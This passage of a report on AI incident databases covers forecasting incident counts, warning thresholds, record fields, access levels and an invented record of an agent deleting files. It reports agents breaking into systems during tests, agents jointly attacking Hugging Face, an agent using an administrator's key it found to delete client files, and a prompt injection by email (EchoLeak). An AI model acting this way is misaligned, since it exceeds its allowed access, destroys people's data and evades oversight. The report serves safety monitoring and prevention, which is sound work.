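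There are also reasons to expect less. The impossible tasks were an accident that test designers can mostly avoid. In OpenAI's later experiments, the instructions and software that its customers use could reduce the agents' tendency to attack computer systems during the same test more than a hundredfold. The break-in is therefore better evidence about what may happen in the next internal test than about what a customer's coding agent will do.

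Nobody can yet put a number on this as the NRC would. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for recording near misses in AI, so most of the events an analyst would score are missing. There is also no agreed model of the safeguards around an agent, or of how often each one fails. Suppose several experts estimate the chance that each of five escapes could have become a catastrophe, and their answers range from one in 1,000 to one in ten. The expected number of catastrophes from the five would then be between 0.005 and 0.5. That range is about as wide as Mengesha and colleagues, who classify trends in AI harm, would accept before declining to answer.

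Ranking the events is more realistic than assigning probabilities. A reviewer can list the safeguards between each escape and serious harm, and note which failed and which held. In the 27 June case, the monitor worked and the weak point was the decision to continue. Knowing that would have been useful even without a probability.

### Forecasting the number of incidents

The other approach is to extend the count. In late 2025 a team at a forecasting hackathon used the AI Incident Database (AIID) to predict how many incidents it would record each year until 2030. Their main tool was *Poisson regression*, a standard method for counts of separate events. In its simplest form, it assumes that the expected count grows by the same factor every year:

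expected count in year *t* = *A* × *g*^*t*,

where *A* is the starting level and *g* the growth factor. The team let the growth rate change in 2021 and gave recent years more weight. Their central forecast rises from 302 incidents in 2025 to 1,902 in 2030, about 44% a year. The 90% range for 2030 runs from about 1,250 to 2,500.

The team presented this as a six- to elevenfold increase on 215 incidents in 2025, but 215 is the total for 2024 in its own table. Stanford's *AI Index* later counted 362 incidents for 2025. Measured from 362, the forecast for 2030 is a 3.5- to sevenfold increase. The team's central forecast for 2025 was also about 17% too low, even though the year was nearly over. Slow reporting probably explains part of the gap.

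The model predicts 438 incidents for 2026. The AIID added 365 incident numbers between November 2025 and July 2026, a pace of about 487 a year. Some of those are older events, and others come from the editor's search for Kosovo cases, so the prediction is at least roughly right. But the model predicts how many incidents editors will record. The team noted that a single person had compiled about half of the reports in the database, and if that person stopped, the count could fall sharply with no change in the harm.

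### Why the range is probably too narrow

In a basic Poisson model, events happen independently, and the standard deviation of the count is the square root of its average. If incidents average 300 a year, the standard deviation is about 17, so 95% of years should have between about 266 and 334 incidents.

Incident reports tend to arrive in clusters. The Kosovo search alone produced 15 entries in one batch. After OpenAI disclosed its break-in, Anthropic and Meta disclosed cases of their own. Then, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions by two models. If incidents arrived in groups of five, an average of 300 would mean 60 independent groups. The standard deviation would be

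√(300 × 5) ≈ 39,

and the 95% range would widen to between about 224 and 376. An analyst using the narrower range would mistake one extra cluster or two for a change in the trend.

The hackathon team allowed for some of this, so their range for 2030 is hundreds of incidents wide. Uncertainty about growth matters even more over five years. Their range covers average growth of 28% to 47% a year from a starting count of 362 incidents. The *AI Index* figures grew by 56% in 2024 and 55% in 2025. Five more years at 55% would give about 3,200 incidents, well above the range, while growth of 20% would give about 900, well below it. Growth rates in young records can change quickly. For example, the 47% monthly growth in the Loss of Control Observatory's first study had stopped by the spring.

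The team tested the model on each year from 2022 to 2024 by training it on earlier years and comparing its forecast with the recorded total. It predicted 91, 120 and 204 incidents, against recorded totals of 98, 149 and 215. Its average error was about 16 incidents, compared with 26 for a simple rule based on recent averages and growth. This is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because the simple rule was closer in two of the three years and the model's advantage came entirely from 2024.

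The team also adjusted the width of the range until it contained all three totals, then reported that it had covered all three. Even without that adjustment, three years would be too few to test the range, because one that was right only 60% of the time would still contain three totals in a row about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

A stricter test would use years that had played no part in building the model:

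1. Take a copy of the database as it stood on a past date, so that the model can't learn from incidents that editors added later.
2. Choose the model and the width of its range using only that copy, and publish the forecast with its counting rules.
3. Wait until a fixed time after the target year, such as 12 months, before counting its incidents.
4. Compare the errors with those of a simple rule, and check how often the totals fall inside the range and how wide it is.
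5. Repeat this from several starting dates.

Finding out how reliable one-year forecasts are would take a few years. Five-year forecasts are harder to test because the first five-year period that the AIID's editors recorded from start to finish ended only in 2025, and one period isn't enough to judge their reliability.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Even a well-tested forecasting model would rely on data from older AI systems, without the stable conditions that let hydrologists forecast from old floods. Sceptics argue that past failures can't be used to forecast the failures of a new capability, because systems without that capability left no record of them. For example, a database of chatbot errors has no cases of agents deleting files, and one that covers only single agents can't show how agents fail when they work together.

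A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose an agent fails in a certain way with probability *p* in each trial. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

e^(−*pn*) = 0.05, so *pn* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

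Even 10,000 sessions without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of three in 10,000. To be confident that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million sessions without a failure.

The bound holds only if somebody has checked every trial. Anthropic knew of no break-ins in its 141,006 test runs until it searched them. Treating that as a count of zero would have put the rate below 2.1 in 100,000. The search found break-ins in six runs, which InfoQ (2026) also describes. That makes the rate 4.3 in 100,000, twice the supposed upper limit.

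The trials also have to resemble future use and be independent of one another, and in July neither condition held. Of the 533 agents already using the message board when the attack on Hugging Face began, more than 90% soon joined the attack. A developer could test 10,000 agents one at a time, see no attack, and learn almost nothing about what happens when agents can talk to each other.

Sceptics are right that a prediction for 2030 based on today's catalogues deserves little trust, but their case is weaker for forecasts of the next few weeks. The cooperation among agents that surprised people in July had begun on a smaller scale in May, on the same company's computers. A count of past incidents would have missed this early cooperation, but someone reading the agents' messages could have seen it.

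### What a warning threshold should specify

OpenAI's table of missed signals has no thresholds. Staff had alerts, but each time they had to decide how serious the alert was and what to do. A usable threshold specifies in advance what to measure, what level matters, what action to take, and who has to take it.

OpenAI has since adopted a rule that comes close. Automated monitors read its agents' reasoning and actions, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Staff continued on 27 June because they saw no need to stop, but under the new rule they would have had to show that nothing was wrong.

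The first row of this table is OpenAI's rule. The second is the hypothetical hosting company's threshold for refused delete commands, and the third is an invented example of what the operator of a shared database might use.

| Measure | Level | Action | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe alerts about an agent's reasoning or actions | One that staff can't dismiss within 30 minutes | Pause the activity | The safety, security and research teams on call |
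| Delete commands that the server refuses, per 10,000 agent sessions | Five | Withdraw the agents' permission to delete | The engineer on duty |
| Reports of agents escaping through the same software | Three companies in 90 days | Warn all known users of the software within two days | The database's duty editor |

The level depends on what the action costs. If pausing a test wastes $50,000 of computing and staff time, and a break-in would cost $20 million, the rule for weather warnings makes a pause worthwhile whenever the chance of a break-in exceeds 0.25%. Staff could accept hundreds of false alarms for each real one. They might not stay attentive through that many, though, so the company would also need to track how often its alerts are wrong.

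OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved the monitors with this incident in mind, as Google did with its earthquake software, so a new kind of misbehaviour would be a fairer test. An alarm also needs a fallback for when nobody answers. OpenAI is building a system that would end a test automatically if the people on call don't respond within a short time.

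The warning threshold needs rechecking with each new model. Five refused commands per 10,000 sessions might be a good sign of trouble with one agent but meaningless with its successor, which may send fewer commands that get refused and do more damage with those the server accepts.

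## What a shared database should record, and who should see it

Records need to include which model was running so that people can reset warning thresholds for a new model. Which details to collect depends on what the database is for, who reports to it and who reads it. Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe a system by seven design choices. The first is its goal, which can be to learn how to prevent failures or to hold somebody accountable for them, and the other six tend to follow from it.

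| Design choice | Options | Usual choice for learning | Usual choice for accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims or outsiders, to a public or private body | Staff and companies, to a body that can't punish them | Companies and the public, to a regulator |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Any | Any |
| How far the risk developed | Hazard, hazard exposed to the outside world, near miss or harm | All of these | Mostly serious harm |
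| Enforcement | Voluntary or required by law | Voluntary | Required by law |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Open for companies, anonymous for victims and outsiders |
| What happens next | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing of lessons | Audits and penalties |

Some of these choices conflict. Anonymity makes people more willing to report, but an analyst can't contact an anonymous reporter to ask which version of an agent was running. Demanding detailed evidence can backfire, because companies may keep fewer documents if they expect them to end up in court. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if courts could not obtain the report.

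Learning and accountability usually need separate reporting systems, but a shared database could serve both by combining facts from the two systems. A neutral body would collect confidential reports from engineers, a regulator would collect mandatory reports from companies, and both would send the facts of each event to the database in the same format. The neutral body would have to withhold each engineer's name and any fact that only that engineer could have known.

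### The fields that a warning needs

A record should have separate dates for the event, its detection and the report. An analyst can then tell whether a company is slow to notice failures or slow to disclose them, and can correct recent counts for late reports, as epidemiologists do. If a record has only the date an editor created it, older cases, such as some that Atherton added from Kosovo, can look like a surge in new ones.

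Reporters often don't know exactly when a failure began. Sidhu and colleagues propose a form on which reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. This is better than letting them leave a date blank, because a blank could also mean that they overlooked the question.

Recording the exact model and version lets investigators group failures of the same system (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, 2025). A product name isn't enough, because the maker may have replaced the underlying model without renaming the product. Ezell and colleagues also want developers to log the changes to each version, which would help an analyst check whether deletions began after an update.

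For agents, the record should also cover how much they could do without a person's approval, which tools they had, and what those tools allowed. Ezell and colleagues cite a case in which an agent with remote access to a user's computer made it unusable by changing the system. A company that reads about such a case can restrict its own agents' access the same day, whereas retraining a model could take months.

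A shared database should record the harm that occurred and the harm that could have occurred in separate fields. An agent might delete a test folder that somebody restores in ten minutes, but the permission it used might also have covered a hospital's patient records. A single severity rating would either hide the danger or exaggerate the loss. If the reporter also lists which safeguards failed and which held, a reviewer can rank the event by how close it came to serious harm, much as nuclear engineers rank accident precursors.

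Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent failures into three kinds. *System factors* come from how developers trained and built the agent, and *contextual factors* come from its task, tools and information. *Cognitive errors* are faults in how the agent handles that information, such as overlooking a warning or misinterpreting a request. The term doesn't imply that the agent thinks like a person. A single failure can have causes of all three kinds, so the reporting form should accept several causes, each marked "known" or "potential".

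Exposure is harder to fit into an incident record, because it is measured for a product over a period. Suppose people use an agent in a million sessions every month, and it deletes customers' files six times in a year, twice in each of three months. If the company reports usage only for months with incidents, the database will cover three million sessions and show a rate of two deletions per million. The true rate is six in 12 million, or 0.5 per million. Companies therefore need to supply usage figures every month, including months when nothing went wrong.

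Each record should link to earlier failures with the same cause, near misses in the preceding weeks, and entries on the same event in other databases.

### Three templates

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes the OECD's template, which has 29 criteria. The OECD started with 88 candidates from four existing frameworks, including its own monitor and the AI Incident Database. It kept ten that appeared in at least three of the four and added 19 to fill gaps.

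The OECD requires an incident report to include seven things: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, the severity, and the type of harm. The date and the system's name and version are optional. A report could therefore meet these requirements and still be useless for finding out whether a particular model had become more dangerous.

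*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) proposes components for mandatory reports that could also guide voluntary ones. CSET, which published the paper, describes the list as intentionally high-level. The European Commission has drafted templates for the reports that the AI Act requires. Sidhu and colleagues compare these approaches.

| | OECD | CSET | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Date of first known occurrence | A timeline | Start, end and detection dates |
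| System | Name, version, autonomy and links with other AI systems | Published technical documents about the model, system and data | EU database number, serial or batch number, and software version |
| Cause | Categories such as direct cause or human error, with space to explain | Detailed categories from the outset | Open questions at first, with the root cause in a final report |
| Harm | Type, severity and, where possible, amount | Also whether it can be remedied and how often it occurs | Type and severity |
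| Those affected | Groups such as children, workers and businesses | People and organisations | Mainly users |

The Commission's approach is the best of the three on dates, although Sidhu and colleagues note that "end date" could mean the day somebody repaired the system or the day the harm stopped. Its focus on users is a weakness, because the victim of a cloned voice has usually never used the software that cloned it. The OECD's approach covers victims better and comes closest to measuring exposure, with what it calls "breadth of deployment". But this has only four main levels, from a pilot project to use across several sectors or countries, so a chatbot already used worldwide could gain 100 million users without changing level.

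A database for early warning could start with the OECD's criteria, add the Commission's dates, and make the date and version compulsory, with "unknown" as an acceptable answer. Perset and colleagues expect others to make more fields mandatory where they need to. Sidhu and colleagues would keep the first report short by asking only for what a reporter can reasonably provide at that stage. The database would give the report a number, which the reporter would use to send details later.

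### One incident or many

If one faulty update causes an agent to delete the files of 50 customers, an editor could record one incident or 50. This choice can reverse a trend. If a developer fixed most of its agent's faults but the remaining ones affected many more customers, the number of incidents could rise when counted by customer even though the number of faults fell.

| | First year | Second year |
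|---|---|---|
| Separate faults | 10 | 2 |
| Customers who lost files | 10 | 100 |

Faults fell by 80%, while the number of customers harmed rose tenfold. An engineer deciding what to repair needs the number of faults, and an insurer needs the number of customers harmed. The database should therefore store both, with one parent record for each fault and a short entry for each customer harmed, similar to the variants in the AI Incident Database. Paeth and colleagues think a method for handling repeats is especially important when a database has to record every instance of harm.

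Editors also need a rule for when to start a new parent record. They could start one whenever the cause or the system differs, and keep uncertain cases separate but linked. Editors can combine two linked records later more easily than they can separate 50 customers already merged into one total.

### Categories that change

Fixed categories make incidents easy to count, but they can hide important differences. Ezell and colleagues give the example of two accidents involving the same kind of self-driving car. In one, the car braked unexpectedly, and in the other, it misidentified a stop sign. A database might classify both as collisions with the same type of injury and technical cause, even though each would require a different fix from engineers.

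A written description preserves details that categories leave out and can reveal a failure that nobody had a category for. It is also slower to analyse, and two people may describe the same event in different words. Frase and Dixon, in *AI Incident Collection*, recommend collecting both structured and unstructured data. The database should keep the description permanently, and editors can add category labels and revise them later.

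Categories have to change as the technology changes. Paeth and colleagues plan to align the AI Incident Database's "issues" with the OECD's "hazards". Editors can keep old figures comparable by labeling one set of incidents under both schemes. If 40 out of 200 incidents count as "loss of control" under the old scheme and 60 under the new one, the new category is 1.5 times as broad, so an old total of 100 would correspond to about 150 under the new scheme.

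That correction assumes the mix of incidents was similar in earlier years. Relabelling the old descriptions is more reliable, and a language model could do most of the relabelling if people checked a sample. Every label should include the version number of its scheme, so that readers can tell when an apparent new danger is only the result of a changed definition.

### Agents' logs and users' privacy

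An agent's complete log contains the user's requests, the agent's written reasoning, every command it sent and every response it received. Investigators may need all of this to work out why, for example, the agent deleted a folder. But the log may also contain passwords, medical records or messages from people who never agreed to take part.

Ezell and colleagues would put a redacted log in the incident report and have the company keep the full one for investigators. Deciding how long to keep it is difficult. They note that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after detecting a violation of its rules. Anthropic discovered Claude's false murder tip after 72 days, so under a 30-day limit investigators might have had nothing to examine.

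Keeping all data for years would expose every user's activity in order to investigate a few failures. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping data for a limited period by default, and for longer when an incident needs investigation or an agent does riskier work, such as making purchases from a user's account. Some business customers have agreements under which the AI company stores no data. Failures in their sessions may be impossible to explain unless the customers keep logs themselves.

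### One database or several linked ones

A single central database would have one set of definitions and one place to search. But most people don't take their complaints to a central authority. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which 81% of consumers who had problems with products had told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer, and only 10% a government agency. If AI users behave similarly, companies will receive most of the reports, and a central database will depend on what they pass on.

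Separate databases create extra work for companies and analysts. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. A company may have to describe one break-in several times, and analysts then have to combine accounts that use different definitions.

The US Coast Guard's National Response Center avoids part of this problem. It takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea through a single contact point, then forwards them to the responsible agencies. In nuclear power, countries generally need a national reporting system before they can join the international one, so national officials can select the cases that matter to other countries. For AI, Dixon and Frase also favour linked systems with a common standard. Linked systems seem the better design, as long as each database has a deadline for passing on failures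 that could affect other companies.

Linked databases will hold duplicates. In October 2026 a new register, ai-incidents.eu, combined 25,824 records from seven collections, including the OECD's monitor, the AI Incident Database, and a list of court cases involving invented citations. The Austrian newspaper Heute points out that several records may describe the same event, so the total isn't a count of separate incidents. The OECD's monitor held about 18,000 entries that autumn. If the register included all of them, they would make up about 70% of its records, and any trend in the total would mostly reflect the OECD's methods.

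Suppose three collections list 100, 60 and 40 cases of deleted files. If 30 cases appear in exactly two collections and ten appear in all three, the number of separate cases is

100 + 60 + 40 − 30 − (2 × 10) = 150.

Adding up the lists would give 200 cases, a third too many. The register's editors should link the duplicates under one shared ID number and keep each collection's own entry. Deleting the extra copies would remove the overlap that researchers need to estimate how many cases are on none of the lists.

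### Who should see what

Three levels of access would let other companies learn from a failure without exposing users or helping attackers, which publishing everything would do.

| Reader | Information | Use |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Dates, product and version, description, harm and suspected causes | Checking a product or preventing a known failure |
| Vetted researchers | Detailed usage figures and redacted logs | Calculating rates and finding patterns |
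| Authorities and investigators | Identities, full logs and the exact method of an attack | Establishing the cause and protecting those at risk |

The third level needs its own divisions, because an office that issues fines shouldn't be able to open an engineer's confidential account. The database also shouldn't store full logs, since a single theft would expose many companies' secrets. It could instead record who holds each log and until when.

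Ezell and colleagues' case study of EchoLeak illustrates what the public level leaves out. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office software, that let an attacker obtain private data by sending an email with hidden instructions, without the user doing anything. Researchers told Microsoft, which fixed it. The public notices described what could happen but omitted the details that would explain why Copilot followed the hidden instructions, so outsiders could not judge how well the fix addressed the cause. Under a system with levels of access, vetted researchers could have checked this.

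Until a developer fixes a flaw, the database should give the developer details of how the attack works and give users only advice on protecting themselves. It could publish the method after the fix. But Wei and Heim note that AI failures are often probabilistic and harder to fix than ordinary software flaws, so a complete fix might never come. A deadline, such as 90 days, would force a decision about publication, and the editors could extend it if publishing would still put people in danger.

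### Correcting disputed entries

A developer may insist that its agent did what the user asked, while the user blames the agent. The database's editors can publish the incident without settling the dispute, but they should identify the source of each claim. According to Heute, ai-incidents.eu distinguishes statements from providers, accounts from those affected, and independent investigations, and records whether the problem has been fixed.

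Paeth and colleagues describe how reviewers can upgrade a cause from "potential" to "known", or downgrade it, as evidence arrives. When an entry changes, the database should keep the earlier version and record the date and reason. It should also publish any objection from the company involved beside the entry. An editor with no stake in the outcome should decide whether to make the change. At ai-incidents.eu, this editor may have to come from outside, because the German company that runs the register also develops AI products.

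Corrections have to reach the data that people download. The AI Incident Database's entry on the 2023 earthquake alerts, for example, gives the right date only in a note, so anyone who analyses just the date field will miss it. If a database's operators have sent out a warning based on a faulty record, they should send the correction to everyone who received the warning.

### A complete record

In this invented case, an accounting firm asks a coding agent to free up space on a server it rents from a hosting company. The agent finds an administrator's key, a code that gives it far more power than its own account, and deletes the firm's client files.

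| Field | Entry | Certainty | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Number 417, second version | Known | Public |
| Event date | 3 March 2026, 14:10 | Known | Public |
| Detection date | 4 March, 09:10, by the accounting firm | Known | Public |
| Report dates | 6 March, updated 20 March | Known | Public |
| Description | Asked to free up disk space, the agent deleted client files and their online backup | Known | Public |
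| System | Agent A, version 4.2, running on Model M, version 7 | Known | Public |
| Deployment and autonomy | Live server, with no human approval of individual commands | Known | Public |
| Tools and permissions | Command line, and a key that allowed deletion of files and backups | Known | Public |
| Location of the key | Name and path of a settings file | Known | Authorities |
| Harm that occurred | 12,000 files deleted, of which 600 were unrecoverable; cost of $9,000 | Files known, cost estimated | Public |
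| Harm that could have occurred | Loss of 40 other customers' files, which the key also covered | Estimated | Public |
| Safeguards | The limit on permissions failed; an offline copy saved most files | Known | Public |
| Suspected causes | An overly powerful key; the agent's misinterpretation of the request | Key known, misinterpretation potential | Public |
| Exposure | 30,000 agent sessions at the hosting company in the seven days up to the deletion | Known | Researchers |
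| Count | One fault, one customer | Known | Public |
| Related events | 21 refused delete commands in the same seven days; two similar deletions in another database | Refusals known, common cause potential | Researchers |
| Action taken | Hosting company cancelled the key on 4 March | Known | Public |
| Full log | Held by the hosting company until the investigation ends | Known | Authorities |
| Dispute | Developer says that the agent followed the request | Unresolved | Public |

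This record would be most useful for preventing the same failure elsewhere. An engineer at another company could search for similar keys, remove them, and keep a backup that no agent can reach. The public fields are enough to do this, even though the dispute about the agent's interpretation is unresolved.

It could also help somebody notice a new kind of failure. Agents had deleted files before, but the two related cases might show that they were increasingly using keys they had come across. An analyst could spot this only if the description mentioned the key, since "data loss" would be the obvious category for all three.

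One record is of little use for estimating how often agents delete files, because one deletion in 30,000 sessions is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 1.2 million to one in 5,400. The 21 refused commands in 30,000 sessions are more informative. They amount to seven per 10,000 sessions, which is above the threshold of five that the hosting company in the earlier example had set.

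Under that company's rule, the engineer on duty would have withdrawn the agents' permission to delete. That might not have saved the files, because the administrator's key bypassed the agents' own permissions. The company would therefore have good reason to keep the threshold but have the engineer pause the agents instead, until somebody finds out why they are trying to delete so much.
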